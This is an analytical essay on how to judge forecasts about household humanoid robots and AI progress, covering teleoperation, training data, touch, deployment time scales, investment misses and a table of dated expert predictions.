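The biggest difficulty in judging forecasts about home robots is telling autonomous work from teleoperation. The robot company 1X introduced its household humanoid, NEO, in 2025 with a price and a shipping date. According to BGR, NEO could barely do anything on its own, so it needed a human operator to perform tasks. 1X has since announced a software update that lets the robot generate a video of a task from a spoken or written request and learn from the video. Delivering NEO on time would fulfill a forecast about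 deliveries, but a forecast that robots will do chores without human help needs separate evidence.

NEO is typical in this respect. Brooks says that a remote operator is always in control when humanoid companies show their robots handling objects in person, even though the companies' videos show robots working alone. He also says that all their plans for customers' homes involve a remote operator. Brooks is a critic of the industry and may overstate how universal the practice is, but reports from the industry's own events are broadly consistent with his claims. Jacobs reports that at the Humanoids Summit in California, the head of Gatlin Robotics wore a virtual-reality headset to guide a cleaning robot as it tried to scrub a brick wall.

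Companies also use teleoperation to collect training data. Many start-ups have people in headsets steer robots through tasks so that the software can learn from the recordings. A company may therefore have reason to put robots in homes before they can do much, so early shipments are weak evidence that the robots are ready.

A robot that needs occasional help could still be worth buying, but a fleet needs more remote operators than the average demand suggests. If each robot needs an operator 10% of the time, ten robots need one operator on average. But if the requests come at random, at least two of the ten will need help at the same moment about 26% of the time. In real homes the requests will cluster, because many households want the dishes done after dinner. Waymo had a severe version of this problem when the San Francisco power cut made many of its cars request help at once.

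Whether forecasts of humanoids came true also depends on what counts as a humanoid. Between 2012 and 2018, Brooks's earlier company, Rethink Robotics, delivered thousands of robots called Baxter and Sawyer to factories. He calls them upper-body humanoids. One Sawyer in Oregon had run for 35,236 hours, equivalent to four years nonstop, when its factory shut it down in late 2025. If these robots count, humanoids were doing factory work at scale years before the present boom, but if a humanoid must have legs, Agility's hundreds of Digits look more like the start of such work.

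Brooks expects companies to keep broadening the meaning of "humanoid". He predicts that humanoids will soon have wheels instead of feet, some will have one arm or three, and many will have grippers or suction cups instead of hands, but people will still call them humanoids. This would make it easier for today's predictions about humanoids to come true, as happened with "flying car". Forecasters who care whether a robot has legs or fingers should specify this in their predictions.

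### What the makers said at the end of 2025

Humanoid developers were more cautious than their investors. Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company had been trying to work out how to make a humanoid that also "does useful work". He said that moving boxes in controlled settings was feasible, but that a robot butler was out of reach because current systems were too unreliable for complex jobs. His remark is some of the best evidence available on what humanoids could do at the time, because his company sells two-legged robots and he had a commercial incentive to say the opposite.

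Others at the Humanoids Summit agreed with him. Kaan Dogrusoz, the head of Weave, said humanoids "are not yet well-defined products" and compared two-legged ones to the Newton, Apple's handheld computer of the 1990s. The Newton failed, but smartphones succeeded with much the same idea a decade later. Nicolaus Radford, whose company Persona AI is developing a welding robot for a shipbuilder, said current robots were far from able to help in the home and asked the industry to be realistic about how quickly customers would adopt them.

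Some of this caution doesn't conflict with the speaker's interests. Weave earns money from robots that fold laundry in laundromats, so saying that a general household humanoid is far off doesn't hurt its business. Jeff Mahler of Ambi Robotics said that humanoids might solve niche problems but that people were wrong to expect a revolution soon. Founders may also want to lower expectations before they miss a delivery date. But the optimists have interests too. Jensen Huang, who said that humanoid technology was "just around the corner", runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI developers use.

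Forecasts of robot prices tend to leave out the other costs of deployment. Ani Kelkar, a partner at the consulting firm McKinsey, said that of every $100 companies spend on deploying robots today, only about $20 goes on the machine itself. Most of the rest pays for installation and for safety equipment that protects people from heavy, fast-moving machinery. Humanoids might avoid some of this expense because they are lighter (Unitree's G1 weighs 77 pounds and Tesla's Optimus 125). But halving the price of the robot would cut the total bill by only 10% if the other costs stayed the same, so a forecaster could be right about falling prices and still be wrong about sales.

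Kelkar also said that people come to expect too much when they watch videos of robots doing laundry and extrapolate to "a butler in my house that can do everything". Simon made the same kind of extrapolation in his 1957 chess prediction. By 2025, however, many of the people giving the demonstrations were themselves warning against such extrapolation.

### Being wrong about the money

In 2024 the State of AI Report predicted that investment in humanoids would trail off over the following year because companies would struggle to make products that enough customers wanted to buy. Instead, investment rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025. The State of AI Report's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* counts the prediction as a miss and tries to explain it.

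Much of the money went to one company, Figure, which raised more than $1 billion in September 2025 at a valuation of $39 billion, up from $2.6 billion nineteen months earlier. Without that round, the total would still have been close to $2 billion, well above the year before, so the forecast would have failed anyway.

The total depends on what one counts. Kelkar estimated 2025 investment in humanoid start-ups at roughly $5 billion. Macao News reports $10.8 billion in China alone, but that figure covers all robotics and "embodied AI" (AI with a body). Grading the forecast requires comparing two years from the same source. Comparing Kelkar's $5 billion with the State of AI Report's $1.4 billion would make the growth look far larger than either source suggests.

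The authors say they were wrong about investors but may still have been right about the robots. They had assumed that investors would wait for evidence that customers wanted humanoids. Investors instead bet that large AI models would eventually make general-purpose robots work, and were willing to fund companies until then. Makers' statements at the end of 2025 support the authors' doubts about the product. But the prediction was about investment, so they were right not to give themselves half credit for the reason they gave.

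Some invented numbers illustrate the mistake. Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure that humanoid companies will not find product-market fit within a year. She thinks there is a 30% chance that investment will fall if they fail to find it, and a 5% chance if they succeed. Her probability that investment will fall is then 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 25%. Even someone very sceptical about the robots should bet against a fall in investment, unless she also believes that investors will lose patience within the year.

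A company's financial fortunes don't always reflect how well the technology works. A forecaster would have been wrong to conclude from Cruise's closure that driverless taxis couldn't work, or from Figure's valuation that humanoids can do housework.

By July 2026, the State of AI Report had scored 38% on its investment forecasts and 75% on its industry forecasts, which cover adoption, products and company behaviour, counting partial hits as half. Investment may be harder to forecast than products, but with only four investment forecasts and ten industry ones, the gap could easily be luck.

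The forecasters now say they will watch whether customers renew their contracts, how much they use the robots, how often people have to step in, and what maintenance and installation cost. These are better measures of useful work than funding or shipments, and they may eventually affect funding. If customers don't renew and investment collapses in 2027, some people will think the 2024 forecast was prescient, but it will still have been wrong, because it predicted that investors would lose interest within a year.

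## Why AI in software has advanced faster than robots

In 2016 AI researchers expected robots to fold laundry before computers wrote good school essays, but the essays came first by years. Roboticists have since proposed several reasons why robots fell behind, and each suggests a different sign of progress for forecasters to watch. If robots mainly lack data, they should improve as companies record more robot work, but if they lack a sense of touch, more recordings that don't capture touch won't help much.

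### Data

Language models learn from text that people had already written for other purposes. To learn in the same way, robots need recordings that match camera images to motor movements, and until recently hardly anyone kept any. *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (Goldberg, 2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and look at all the training data for a large vision-language model, which takes in both text and images. Someone reading 240 words a minute without sleeping would get through about 13 trillion words in that time. The largest reported robot dataset covered about one year.

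At that rate of collection, Goldberg writes, a general-purpose robot will be available in 100,000 years. But the rate can rise, because much of the data comes from teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot while a computer records every joint. If 100,000 people each did this for eight hours a day, they would record 100,000 years of data in three years. At $20 an hour, their wages would come to about $18 billion. For comparison, Physical Intelligence, a start-up that trains general-purpose models for robots, was in talks in October 2026 at a valuation of about $20 billion (Dina, 2026, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*). The robots and buildings would cost extra, but wages alone don't make the gap impossible to close.

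Varied training data for robots is harder to buy than more hours of data. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence and a professor at Berkeley, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that hiring many more operators would teach the robots more tasks. But he said the company didn't yet know which data would make them faster, more robust or better at handling rare cases (*Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*).

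Simulation produces varied data with little effort, and Goldberg says it works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips. It works badly for handling objects, because the result depends on tiny deformations and on friction that nobody can measure precisely. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people cooking or folding clothes, but software can't yet recover exact finger movements from two-dimensional video.

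Levine thinks the gap is much smaller than Goldberg does. At last count, the robot data at Levine's company was 10 to 100 times smaller than the datasets used for multimodal training (on images and text together). The two men are measuring different things, since Goldberg converts text and images into viewing time, while Levine compares his data with one kind of training set. Levine also admits that any such count is rough, because successive moments in a robot's day look almost the same. Neither knows how much data a useful robot needs, and each has a company to promote. Goldberg co-founded Ambi Robotics and holds up its parcel-sorting machines as a model.

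Experiments at Physical Intelligence suggest that years are a poor unit for measuring robot data. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained eight versions of a model to fold T-shirts and shorts. They used the best 30%, 50% or 80% of the recordings, or all of them, each with and without labels describing how fast and how well the operator had worked. Adding poorer recordings could make the robot worse when there were no labels, but with labels it kept improving. In another test, removing the most varied fifth of the company's data hurt performance on new tasks much more than removing a random fifth.

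### Practice

A coding model can also practise much faster than a robot. It writes a program, other software tests it, and training reinforces whatever worked. If each test takes five seconds and a company runs 10,000 at once, a million attempts take about eight minutes. A robot that needs five minutes to fold a shirt would take nine and a half years to make a million attempts. A thousand robots could finish in three and a half days, but somebody would have to crumple the shirts again after each attempt and repair the grippers.

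Robots can practise much faster in simulation than in the real world, provided the simulator models the task well. Simulators model running far better than cloth, which may help explain why robots outran people earlier than researchers expected but managed laundry later.

Cheaper robots also make real-world practice easier. Levine began in 2014 with a research robot that cost $400,000, later bought $30,000 arms for his laboratory, and now uses arms that cost about $3,000 each. He also argues that physical mistakes are unusually useful for learning. A person may never notice a chatbot's wrong answer, but anyone can see that a shirt is badly folded, and the robot can try again.

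In November 2025 Physical Intelligence published a method that improves its model through the robot's own attempts, and used it to produce specialist models for making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry. Ai and colleagues report that the general π0.7 model matched these specialists, and that it did worse on all of those tasks when trained without recordings of earlier robots' independent attempts. Practice on real robots therefore works, at least for companies with enough robots and the patience to do it.

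### Small errors over many steps

Suppose unloading a dishwasher takes 50 steps, such as opening the door, gripping a cup and lifting it out, and one failed step ruins the chore. A robot that succeeds at each step 99% of the time will finish the chore 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). At 99.9% per step, it will finish 95% of the time.

The odds improve a lot if the robot notices a failed step and can try it again. The table assumes one retry per step, with the same chance of success as the first attempt.

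| Success per step | No retries | Half of failures allow a retry | All failures allow a retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | 26% | 88% |
| 99% | 61% | 78% | 99.5% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 97.5% | 99.995% |

AI gets more chances to correct its mistakes in software than in robots. A coding agent can run its tests, restore the old version of a file and start again, and a programmer can review the result before anyone uses it. A robot can't undo a broken glass, and a person who wants to prevent one has to watch the robot while it works. Errors still accumulate in software tasks, and the Claude Mythos preview's time horizon is several times shorter at an 80% success rate than at 50%.

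Levine says that many household mistakes are easy to correct. One of his company's laundry robots accidentally picked up two T-shirts and, when the spare one got in the way, threw it back in the bin. Another time, the robot stood a fallen shopping bag upright. Nobody had deliberately collected data for either behavior. Levine contrasts housework with driving. A parent might let a child wash dishes unsupervised, because the worst likely outcome is a broken plate, but would never let the child learn to drive that way.

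That argument is convincing for laundry, but much less so for a robot that helps an old person out of the bath. It is also less convincing for longer jobs. Levine ultimately wants a robot that people can leave to run a household for six months or a year. If the robot takes 200 steps a day and each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, it will fail about 36 times in six months, or once every five days. Most owners could tolerate that rate if the robot only dropped socks, but not if it left pans on the stove.

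### Touch

In his September 2025 essay *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, Brooks argues that Figure and Tesla are collecting the wrong data for their humanoids, which they plan to train mainly on video of people using their hands. Dexterity, the ability to grasp and manipulate varied objects, depends on touch and force, and video records neither. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Some of them detect the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip.

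Brooks describes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She can still see her hand and feel the forces in her muscles, but she fumbles repeatedly, fails to pick up a match from the table, and takes four times as long to light one. The films cover only one person and one task, which she could still complete with numb fingertips, but they show that touch helps a great deal.

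AI learned speech, images and language from large amounts of data without anyone working out the rules, but Brooks argues that engineers had first prepared the data in ways that suited human senses or language. Speech systems split sound into frequency bands, image systems look for the same pattern everywhere in a picture, and language models break text into pieces of words. These methods drew on a long history of recording and transmitting sound, pictures and writing. Nobody has a comparable way to record a touch and play it back, so he expects the first profitable deployment of humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

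His colleague Benjie Holson, whom he quotes, says that teleoperated training leaves out force at the wrist, fine finger control, touch, and precision better than one to three centimetres. A robot can fold towels and T-shirts without any of these, which may be one reason companies so often show robots folding laundry.

A reader commented under the essay that sceptics once similarly argued that machines couldn't master language without experience of the things words refer to. Brooks writes that language models astonished most researchers, including him. Another reader mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing requires.

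Holson proposed a "robot Olympics" of fifteen tasks that any eight-year-old can do. Three months after Brooks's essay, Physical Intelligence used the same name to announce that it had solved a series of very difficult manipulation tasks by giving its latest model extra training. Ai and colleagues later tested π0.7 on several of these tasks, including making a peanut butter sandwich and turning a shirt inside out, without such extra training. The robots had simple two-fingered grippers, and the model received camera images and joint positions but no touch data.

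Brooks had told one reader that current approaches "won't be able to learn to do the tasks. Period." That now looks too strong for many household tasks. But none of these results comes close to his example from the same discussion of reaching into the inner pocket of a bag and finding the right object by feel.

### Falling robots

Full-size walking humanoids are also physically dangerous. Brooks explains that they balance by driving stiff legs with powerful motors, and if one falls, its legs can still be moving fast enough to injure somebody. Feeling safe beside a half-size robot may mislead people about a full-size one, because doubling a robot's dimensions multiplies its mass by 8 (2³) and, by his estimate, the energy in its movements by at least as much. The energy of a fall increases 16 times, because the heavier body also falls twice as far. He advises people to stay three metres away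 from a full-size walking robot.

In the comments, someone who appeared to speak for Agility said that its robots work in enclosures away from people, as many industrial robots do. The same person called a 24-month plan for a robot that can safely leave its enclosure "a conservative timeline". The 24 months end in about autumn 2027. Brooks, who was once uncomfortably close to one of Agility's Digit robots when it fell, doubts that the company will meet that date.

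This danger may keep walking robots out of homes, but it doesn't explain why robot arms fixed to a table took so long to learn to fold shirts.

### Four time scales

Even a robot that works well has to reach its customers. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), Brooks argues that people forecast badly because they confuse four processes that run at different speeds. Research takes 10 to 20 years, and often longer, to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. For example, researchers published the first mathematical model of a neuron in 1943, but neural networks became the leading method for image labelling only in 2012. Hype can build within months. Brooks says that San Francisco's buses carried no advertisements for AI agents in mid-2025, and that these advertisements are now everywhere.

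Software usually takes 20 years or more to be deployed at scale, and hardware takes longer. Linux, a free operating system, dates from 1991, but Microsoft didn't adopt it until 2012. Reshaping the economy takes another 50 years or more of continuous deployment, as it did with domestic electricity and shipping containers.

Software is clearly easier to deploy than robots, because an extra copy costs almost nothing and the computers to run it already exist, while somebody has to build, deliver and maintain every robot. Brooks chose the examples for his 20-year rule himself, and ChatGPT's adoption by 100 million people within two months doesn't fit the rule well. It may fit better if deployment means that companies reorganise their work around AI. When a reader suggested that the cycles were getting shorter, Brooks called this the "this time is different" mistake, which is a useful warning but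 not evidence that the cycles have stayed the same length.

He also mixes two of his own time scales in his example of driverless cars. He starts from a 1987 talk about a car driving itself near Munich, but that car was a research project. Waymo first offered driverless rides to the public in 2020, and the rides were in routine use in parts of California within six years.

### What robots learned to do in 2025 and 2026

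Optimists point to vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and output robot movements. Developers start with a vision-language model that can already recognise a dishwasher, then train it on recordings of robots. This partly answers Goldberg, because the robot doesn't have to learn everything about the world from robot data. π0.7, for example, combines Google's four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model with an 860-million-parameter "action expert" that turns Gemma's output into movements. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics and Nvidia's GR00T N1, both from 2025, are also vision-language-action models.

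Robots must also work in places they haven't been trained in. In April 2025 Physical Intelligence acknowledged that researchers had evaluated its first model and other recent ones in settings that closely matched their training. It introduced π0.5 as a model that could cope with entirely new homes. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Figure published results for its Helix 2.5 model from 30 homes that were new to its robots. The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds.

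| Test | Who ran it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7, tasks in its training data | Its maker | Often above 90% |
| π0.7, new tasks or familiar tasks on a new robot | Its maker | 60–80% |
| π0.7, folding a shirt on a robot with no laundry data | Its maker | 80% |
| Helix 2.5, whole chores in 30 new homes | Its maker | 56% |
| Helix 2.5 without Figure's data on human behaviour | Its maker | 9% |

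The rise in success rate from 9% to 56% is some of the best evidence that recordings of people can help robots. It counts against Brooks's criticism, a year earlier, of Figure's plan to teach its robots from video of people. But jobs with towels and beds need little sense of touch, and a robot that fails almost half the time would have no realistic chance of completing 90 of the 100 chores in the earlier household question.

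The shirt-folding result is less impressive than it sounds, because π0.7 was compared with people using a robot that was new to them. The ten operators were experienced, with an average of 375 hours of practice, and they succeeded 80.6% of the time when steering the same robot. π0.7 therefore matched skilled people's first attempts with an awkward machine, not the performance of someone folding by hand or of an operator who had practised on that robot for a week.

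Ai and colleagues also tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms absent from its training data. The 14 scenarios each had three to six instructions, and the published score is the share of instructions the robot followed. A robot that follows 90% of its instructions would complete three in a row 73% of the time and six in a row 53% of the time. These scores can't be compared directly with Figure's 56%, because Figure counted a trial as a success only if the robot completed the whole task.

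A robot's success can also depend on how its task is explained. In an early experiment with an air fryer, Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model succeeded 5% of the time, but this rose to 95% after researchers spent half an hour improving their explanation of the task, according to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup, says its new robot brain*. Few owners would spend that long on every appliance. To avoid this, the company has a person talk the robot through a task, then trains another model to give those instructions. On five tasks, this worked about as well as live coaching.

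The researchers admit that they can't always tell which tasks are new to the robot, because their dataset is so large that it may contain similar ones. They say nobody has collected robot data on loading an air fryer, but similar appliances appear in their videos of people and in outside datasets.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) notes that robotics has no widely accepted standard benchmarks and that Physical Intelligence compared π0.7 mainly with its own earlier models. A much less flattering outside figure comes from Multiverse Computing, which makes compressed versions of AI models. It reports that the older π0.5 scored 20.5% on the public benchmark MolmoSpaces, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI*. Multiverse was promoting its own version, which scored 30.8%, so this isn't a neutral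 test either, and the figure doesn't measure π0.7.

### Learning on the job

Levine expects companies to start with a robot that does one useful thing, collect data while it works, use the data to improve it, and then give it more to do, rather than finish a household robot in the laboratory before shipping it. He calls this a flywheel. A robot might begin by making coffee and end up running the coffee shop. People working beside it would correct it, and could do so in plain words. His team found that a robot could learn from being told "put the cup in the sink". In September 2025 he hoped that a useful robot would be at work within one or two years, and his median estimate for one that can run a house was five years.

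Goldberg also favors training AI on data from working robots, though he would combine it with conventional engineering to make the robots reliable enough to sell. Ambi's machines have collected 22 years of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million packages. That is over twenty times as much as the largest robot dataset in his comparison, but it comes from robots doing a narrow range of jobs.

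The early part of Levine's forecast has been fairly accurate. 中村 (2026), in the Japanese article *AIの土台を作る企業、現場で育てる企業*, reports that Weave's laundry robots in San Francisco and Ultra's order-packing robots in warehouses use Physical Intelligence's models. Physical Intelligence opened its models to outside developers in October (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). A laundry company whose robots often fail to grasp clothes can now record more examples of grasping and train the model on them. Some early users had connection problems, and developers still have to handle failures themselves.

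One customer quoted by Physical Intelligence reported better speed and reliability with each new model and less strain on its remote staff. These gains are encouraging, but they may come from data that Physical Intelligence collected itself rather than from its customers' data. To find out, the company could train two versions of its next model, one with its customers' data and one without, and compare them at a new customer's site.

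Patel also pointed out that use by millions of people hasn't obviously taught language models to do every job. Levine replied that developers already study how people use their models and adjust the models in response, so the process works but still needs people. If robots need as much human attention, their improvement will depend on how many engineers a company can afford as well as how many robots it has at work. Dina reports that Physical Intelligence had no revenue in October 2026, and quotes the company's view that "real-world robotic applications are not easy".

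### Moravec's paradox

Levine says that if people learn one thing about robotics, it should be Moravec's paradox. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but that teaching them to see and move about as well as a one-year-old was very hard, perhaps impossible. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been perceiving and moving for a very long time, so the human brain does both superbly and without effort. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old, and it feels hard because people are still bad at it, but it may not be hard for a machine.

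Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, doubts Moravec's paradox. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published by AI as Normal Technology in January 2026, he says that nobody has ever tested it. A test would take a fair sample of tasks and compare how hard they are for people and for AI. Many tasks are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. AI researchers rarely discuss these tasks because they find them dull or hopeless. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so the paradox appears to hold.

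The 2016 survey of AI researchers allows a small test of the paradox, which implies that computers would write code, essays and proofs before robots could fold laundry or run races. The researchers expected laundry first and proofs last. The paradox was more accurate than the researchers on code, essays and laundry, and probably on proofs, but less accurate on running, which robots mastered earlier than the researchers expected. However, people interested in AI chose these tasks, which is Narayanan's objection. The paradox also gives an order without dates, so nobody could have used it in 1988 to predict when a computer would write a good essay.

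The evolutionary explanation has problems. Narayanan suggests that reasoning may depend on abilities that evolved earlier, in which case a machine couldn't acquire it separately. Programs of the 1970s reasoned well about stacking blocks but failed outside such simple settings. Computer vision was a standard example of Moravec's paradox until it improved abruptly around 2012, through ideas that mostly dated from the 1980s. Narayanan warns that the paradox gives false comfort to people who assume robotics won't have a similar breakthrough.

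*Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic*, a short forum post, quotes a definition of the paradox as the claim that reasoning needs very little computing power and movement needs a lot, and points out that people now use the term differently. Language models are evidence against the claim in that definition. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, whereas the robot model π0.7 folds shirts with about five billion, although nobody knows how many a robot would need to do housework reliably.

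Narayanan distinguishes closed settings, which have fixed rules and quick, reliable checks, from open ones. A computer can play millions of games of chess and get each result immediately, but nobody can grade millions of legal arguments that way. This distinction also explains why robots did well on a cleared race course and still struggle in cluttered kitchens. For a forecaster, how quickly and easily someone can check an attempt is probably a better guide than how hard the task feels to a person.

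### How much of the gap is measurement?

People usually judge AI in software by benchmarks and robots by whether they do useful work at home or in a factory. This makes robots look further behind than they are. Like should be compared with like:

| | Controlled tests | Paid, routine use |
|---|---|---|
| AI in software | Near the top score on several hard benchmarks | Tens of billions of dollars a year in revenue |
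| Robots that handle varied objects | Often above 90% on familiar tasks, 56% on whole chores in new homes | A few laundromats and warehouses |

Robots have improved quickly in controlled tests. Before 2025, developers had hardly tried the AI models that control robots in unfamiliar homes. By September 2026, one company reported success on more than half of whole chores in such homes. If robotics had a standard test, with scores in the news every month, its progress might seem much faster. Such a test is harder to run than one for software, because anyone with access to a software model can give it the same mathematics problems, but laboratories can't easily test their robots in the same messy kitchen.

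AI in software also looks less advanced when people judge it by its effects. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in an essay quoted by the programmer Simon Willison that AI hasn't replaced software engineers, even though the profession is unusually well suited to AI and few regulations stand in the way. Someone who judged coding models as strictly as Brooks judges humanoids might say they haven't taken over the job either.

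Still, measurement can't explain most of the gap. Customers spend tens of billions of dollars a year on AI in software, while one of the best-funded companies in robot learning has no revenue. Driverless taxis are the exception among robots, but they are designed to avoid touching objects, so the gap is widest for robots that have to use their hands.

A tester who sells neither software agents nor robots could compare the two more fairly by assigning them whole jobs in unfamiliar workplaces and counting how many each finishes without help.

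## What experts now predict, and how to weigh it

Many of the open predictions about AI in software concern quantities that someone already measures, such as time horizons. Most open predictions about robots come from people who build or sell robots, and several depend on a breakthrough that nobody has defined.

### AI in software

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI gives March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher. It says it has already built an "automated research intern", which works under human direction on well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI defined and measured that milestone itself. Nobody outside the company can grade the 2028 target until OpenAI states what the automated researcher must do alone, especially whether it must choose its own questions.

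Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that, if the trend continues, AI systems could be capable of tasks that take a person weeks in 2027. It puts the doubling time at roughly four months. At that rate, the 50% time horizon would grow from 16 hours in May 2026 to 80 hours, or two working weeks, in February 2027. The 80% horizon, which was about three hours in May 2026, would reach 80 hours around December 2027. The claim is therefore little more than an extrapolation of the trend, and a small slowdown could make it true at a 50% success rate but false at 80%.

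LEAP's experts expect much slower progress. In its spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when a model would achieve 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert answered 2030, the median superforecaster 2028, and the median member of the public 2037. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. It would reach eight hours in August 2027 even at the older, slower pace of one doubling every 196 days, or at the end of January 2027 if the projection starts from the Mythos result. Accepting the experts' date therefore requires a reason to expect growth to slow sharply.

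In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected slower AI progress than the experts did. They now expect AI to handle eight-hour tasks, and AGI to arrive, sooner than the experts do. Superforecasters used to be too cautious, but whether to move their dates earlier for that reason depends on which survey the dates come from.

LEAP's panelists have also raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity. Among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. If a group keeps revising in one direction, its current forecast probably hasn't moved far enough, but a single revision doesn't establish a pattern. On Metaculus, by contrast, the median date for the first general AI system moved later, from 2031 as of 2025 to October 2032 as of July 2026.

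One long-range forecast may be settled very early. In the Forecasting Research Institute's first LEAP report, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. *Roboti bodo korenito spremenili gospodarstvo*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, reported at the end of November 2026 that language models may have helped prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians would still have to accept the proof, and someone would have to decide whether the help was substantial.

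Ren, who publishes dated predictions on Substack, gave a 90% chance that AI agents would manage eight-hour software tasks at a 50% success rate by the end of March 2027, as measured by METR or other public evaluations. The prediction has already come true, since METR's result for the Mythos preview was at least 16 hours.

| Who | Date made | Claim | Due | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
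| Anthropic | June 2026 | If the trend holds, AI could do tasks that take a person weeks | 2027 | An 80-hour time horizon, at a success rate fixed in advance |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Outside researchers judging whole projects done without help |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 (median) | The site's ruling |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | 2028 (median) | METR's published result |
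| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | The same | 2030 (median) | METR's published result |
| AI Futures Project | 2026 | The takeover of AI research and superintelligence in *AI 2027* | Mid-2028 to mid-2030 | Judges with a definition fixed in advance |
| AI Digest respondents | November 2024–January 2025 | AI better than people at every cognitive task | 2030 (median) | Tests across a fair sample of such tasks |
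| Metaculus users | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 (median) | The site's ruling |
| LEAP experts | November 2025 | 60% chance that AI solves or substantially helps with a Millennium Prize Problem | 2040 | An accepted proof and a ruling on AI's part in it |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | 80% chance that most panelists agree AGI exists | Before 2100; median 2050 if so | A vote of the panel |

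The AI Futures Project got its dates by slowing down its scenario, so they aren't the authors' median forecasts. It also says that the accuracy of AI Digest respondents' benchmark forecasts would "naively" suggest that human-level AI is on course for 2030, but respondents who expected it later were about as accurate.

### Robots

People in the robot industry often give a date for a "ChatGPT moment". *Kolejny rynek czeka na „moment ChatGPT”. Popłyną miliardy dolarów. Szansa dla Polski?*, an article in the Polish business newspaper Parkiet, uses the phrase for robots that reliably do everyday tasks in unfamiliar surroundings, and reports that industry leaders expect this in 2027 or 2028. In CNA's *When will humanoid robots go mainstream?*, it means a breakthrough to mass adoption, which could come years after robots become that reliable.

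Wang Xiaogang, who heads the robot company Daxiao (which Parkiet calls ACE Robotics), told a panel in March 2026 that the moment could come in as little as two years. Parkiet later reported his estimate that AI with a body would be on a path to large-scale commercial use in four to five years. The two estimates concern different events, so he may not have changed his mind. Shao Hao, of the phone maker Vivo's robotics laboratory, told the same panel that the breakthrough could take closer to a decade because cheap training data is hard to get in large amounts. CNA reports that the panelists also thought progress would probably come gradually, industry by industry, in which case nobody will be able to say afterwards which year the moment came.

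Wang Xingxing, the head of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, expects humanoids to be able to do up to 80% of household tasks within ten years. Because "up to" sets no minimum, a checkable version would list 20 chores and require one robot to do at least 16 of them, at a stated price. In the World Economic Forum's *'The hardest advances in robotics are behind us'* (2026), the MIT roboticist Daniela Rus said she could already provide a robot that washes dishes or folds clothes, but that it might cost half a million dollars.

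Hyundai, which owns the robot maker Boston Dynamics, plans to be able to build 30,000 Atlas humanoids a year by 2028. Its pilot line can build up to 1,000. Boston Dynamics hopes to cut assembly time from a day to about an hour in 2027 and to start selling to outside customers that year. Hyundai and Kia have committed to using about 50,000 of the robots in their own factories. Because Hyundai controls both the maker and the first large customer, it can meet these targets without showing that anyone else wants the robots. Amanda McMaster, who oversees Boston Dynamics' finances, told Fortune that making the robots pay for themselves is a bigger challenge than the technical questions.

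*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) offers a useful check on such production plans. It compares robots with earlier products that manufacturers scaled up quickly, and looks at how long factories take to build and whether suppliers can provide enough parts. Even once a factory is built, it may produce fewer robots than it has the capacity to make.

Bank of America expects companies to ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030, according to Fortune (2026). The article gives the growth rate as 86% a year, though the two rounded figures imply about 91%. Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025 but commercial deployments remain limited* puts world production at more than 20,000 in 2025, up from fewer than 2,000 in 2024. To reach 90,000, shipments in 2026 would have to be about 4.5 times the previous year's production. That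 is plausible after a tenfold rise, but if production only doubled, it would reach about 40,000. Judging the forecast will require a full-year count from a source named in advance. Even 90,000 shipments would be weak evidence of usefulness, because real-world use rose by only 10% in 2025, when most new humanoids went to research, data collection and similar purposes.

Analysts' market forecasts can also change abruptly. TechCentral's *From care homes to production lines, the robots are coming* calculates that Grand View Research's new edition implies a humanoid market of $15.3 billion in 2030, almost four times the $4.04 billion in its previous edition. Part of the difference comes from a change of method. The dominant type of robot also changed, from wheeled in the earlier edition to walking in the later one.

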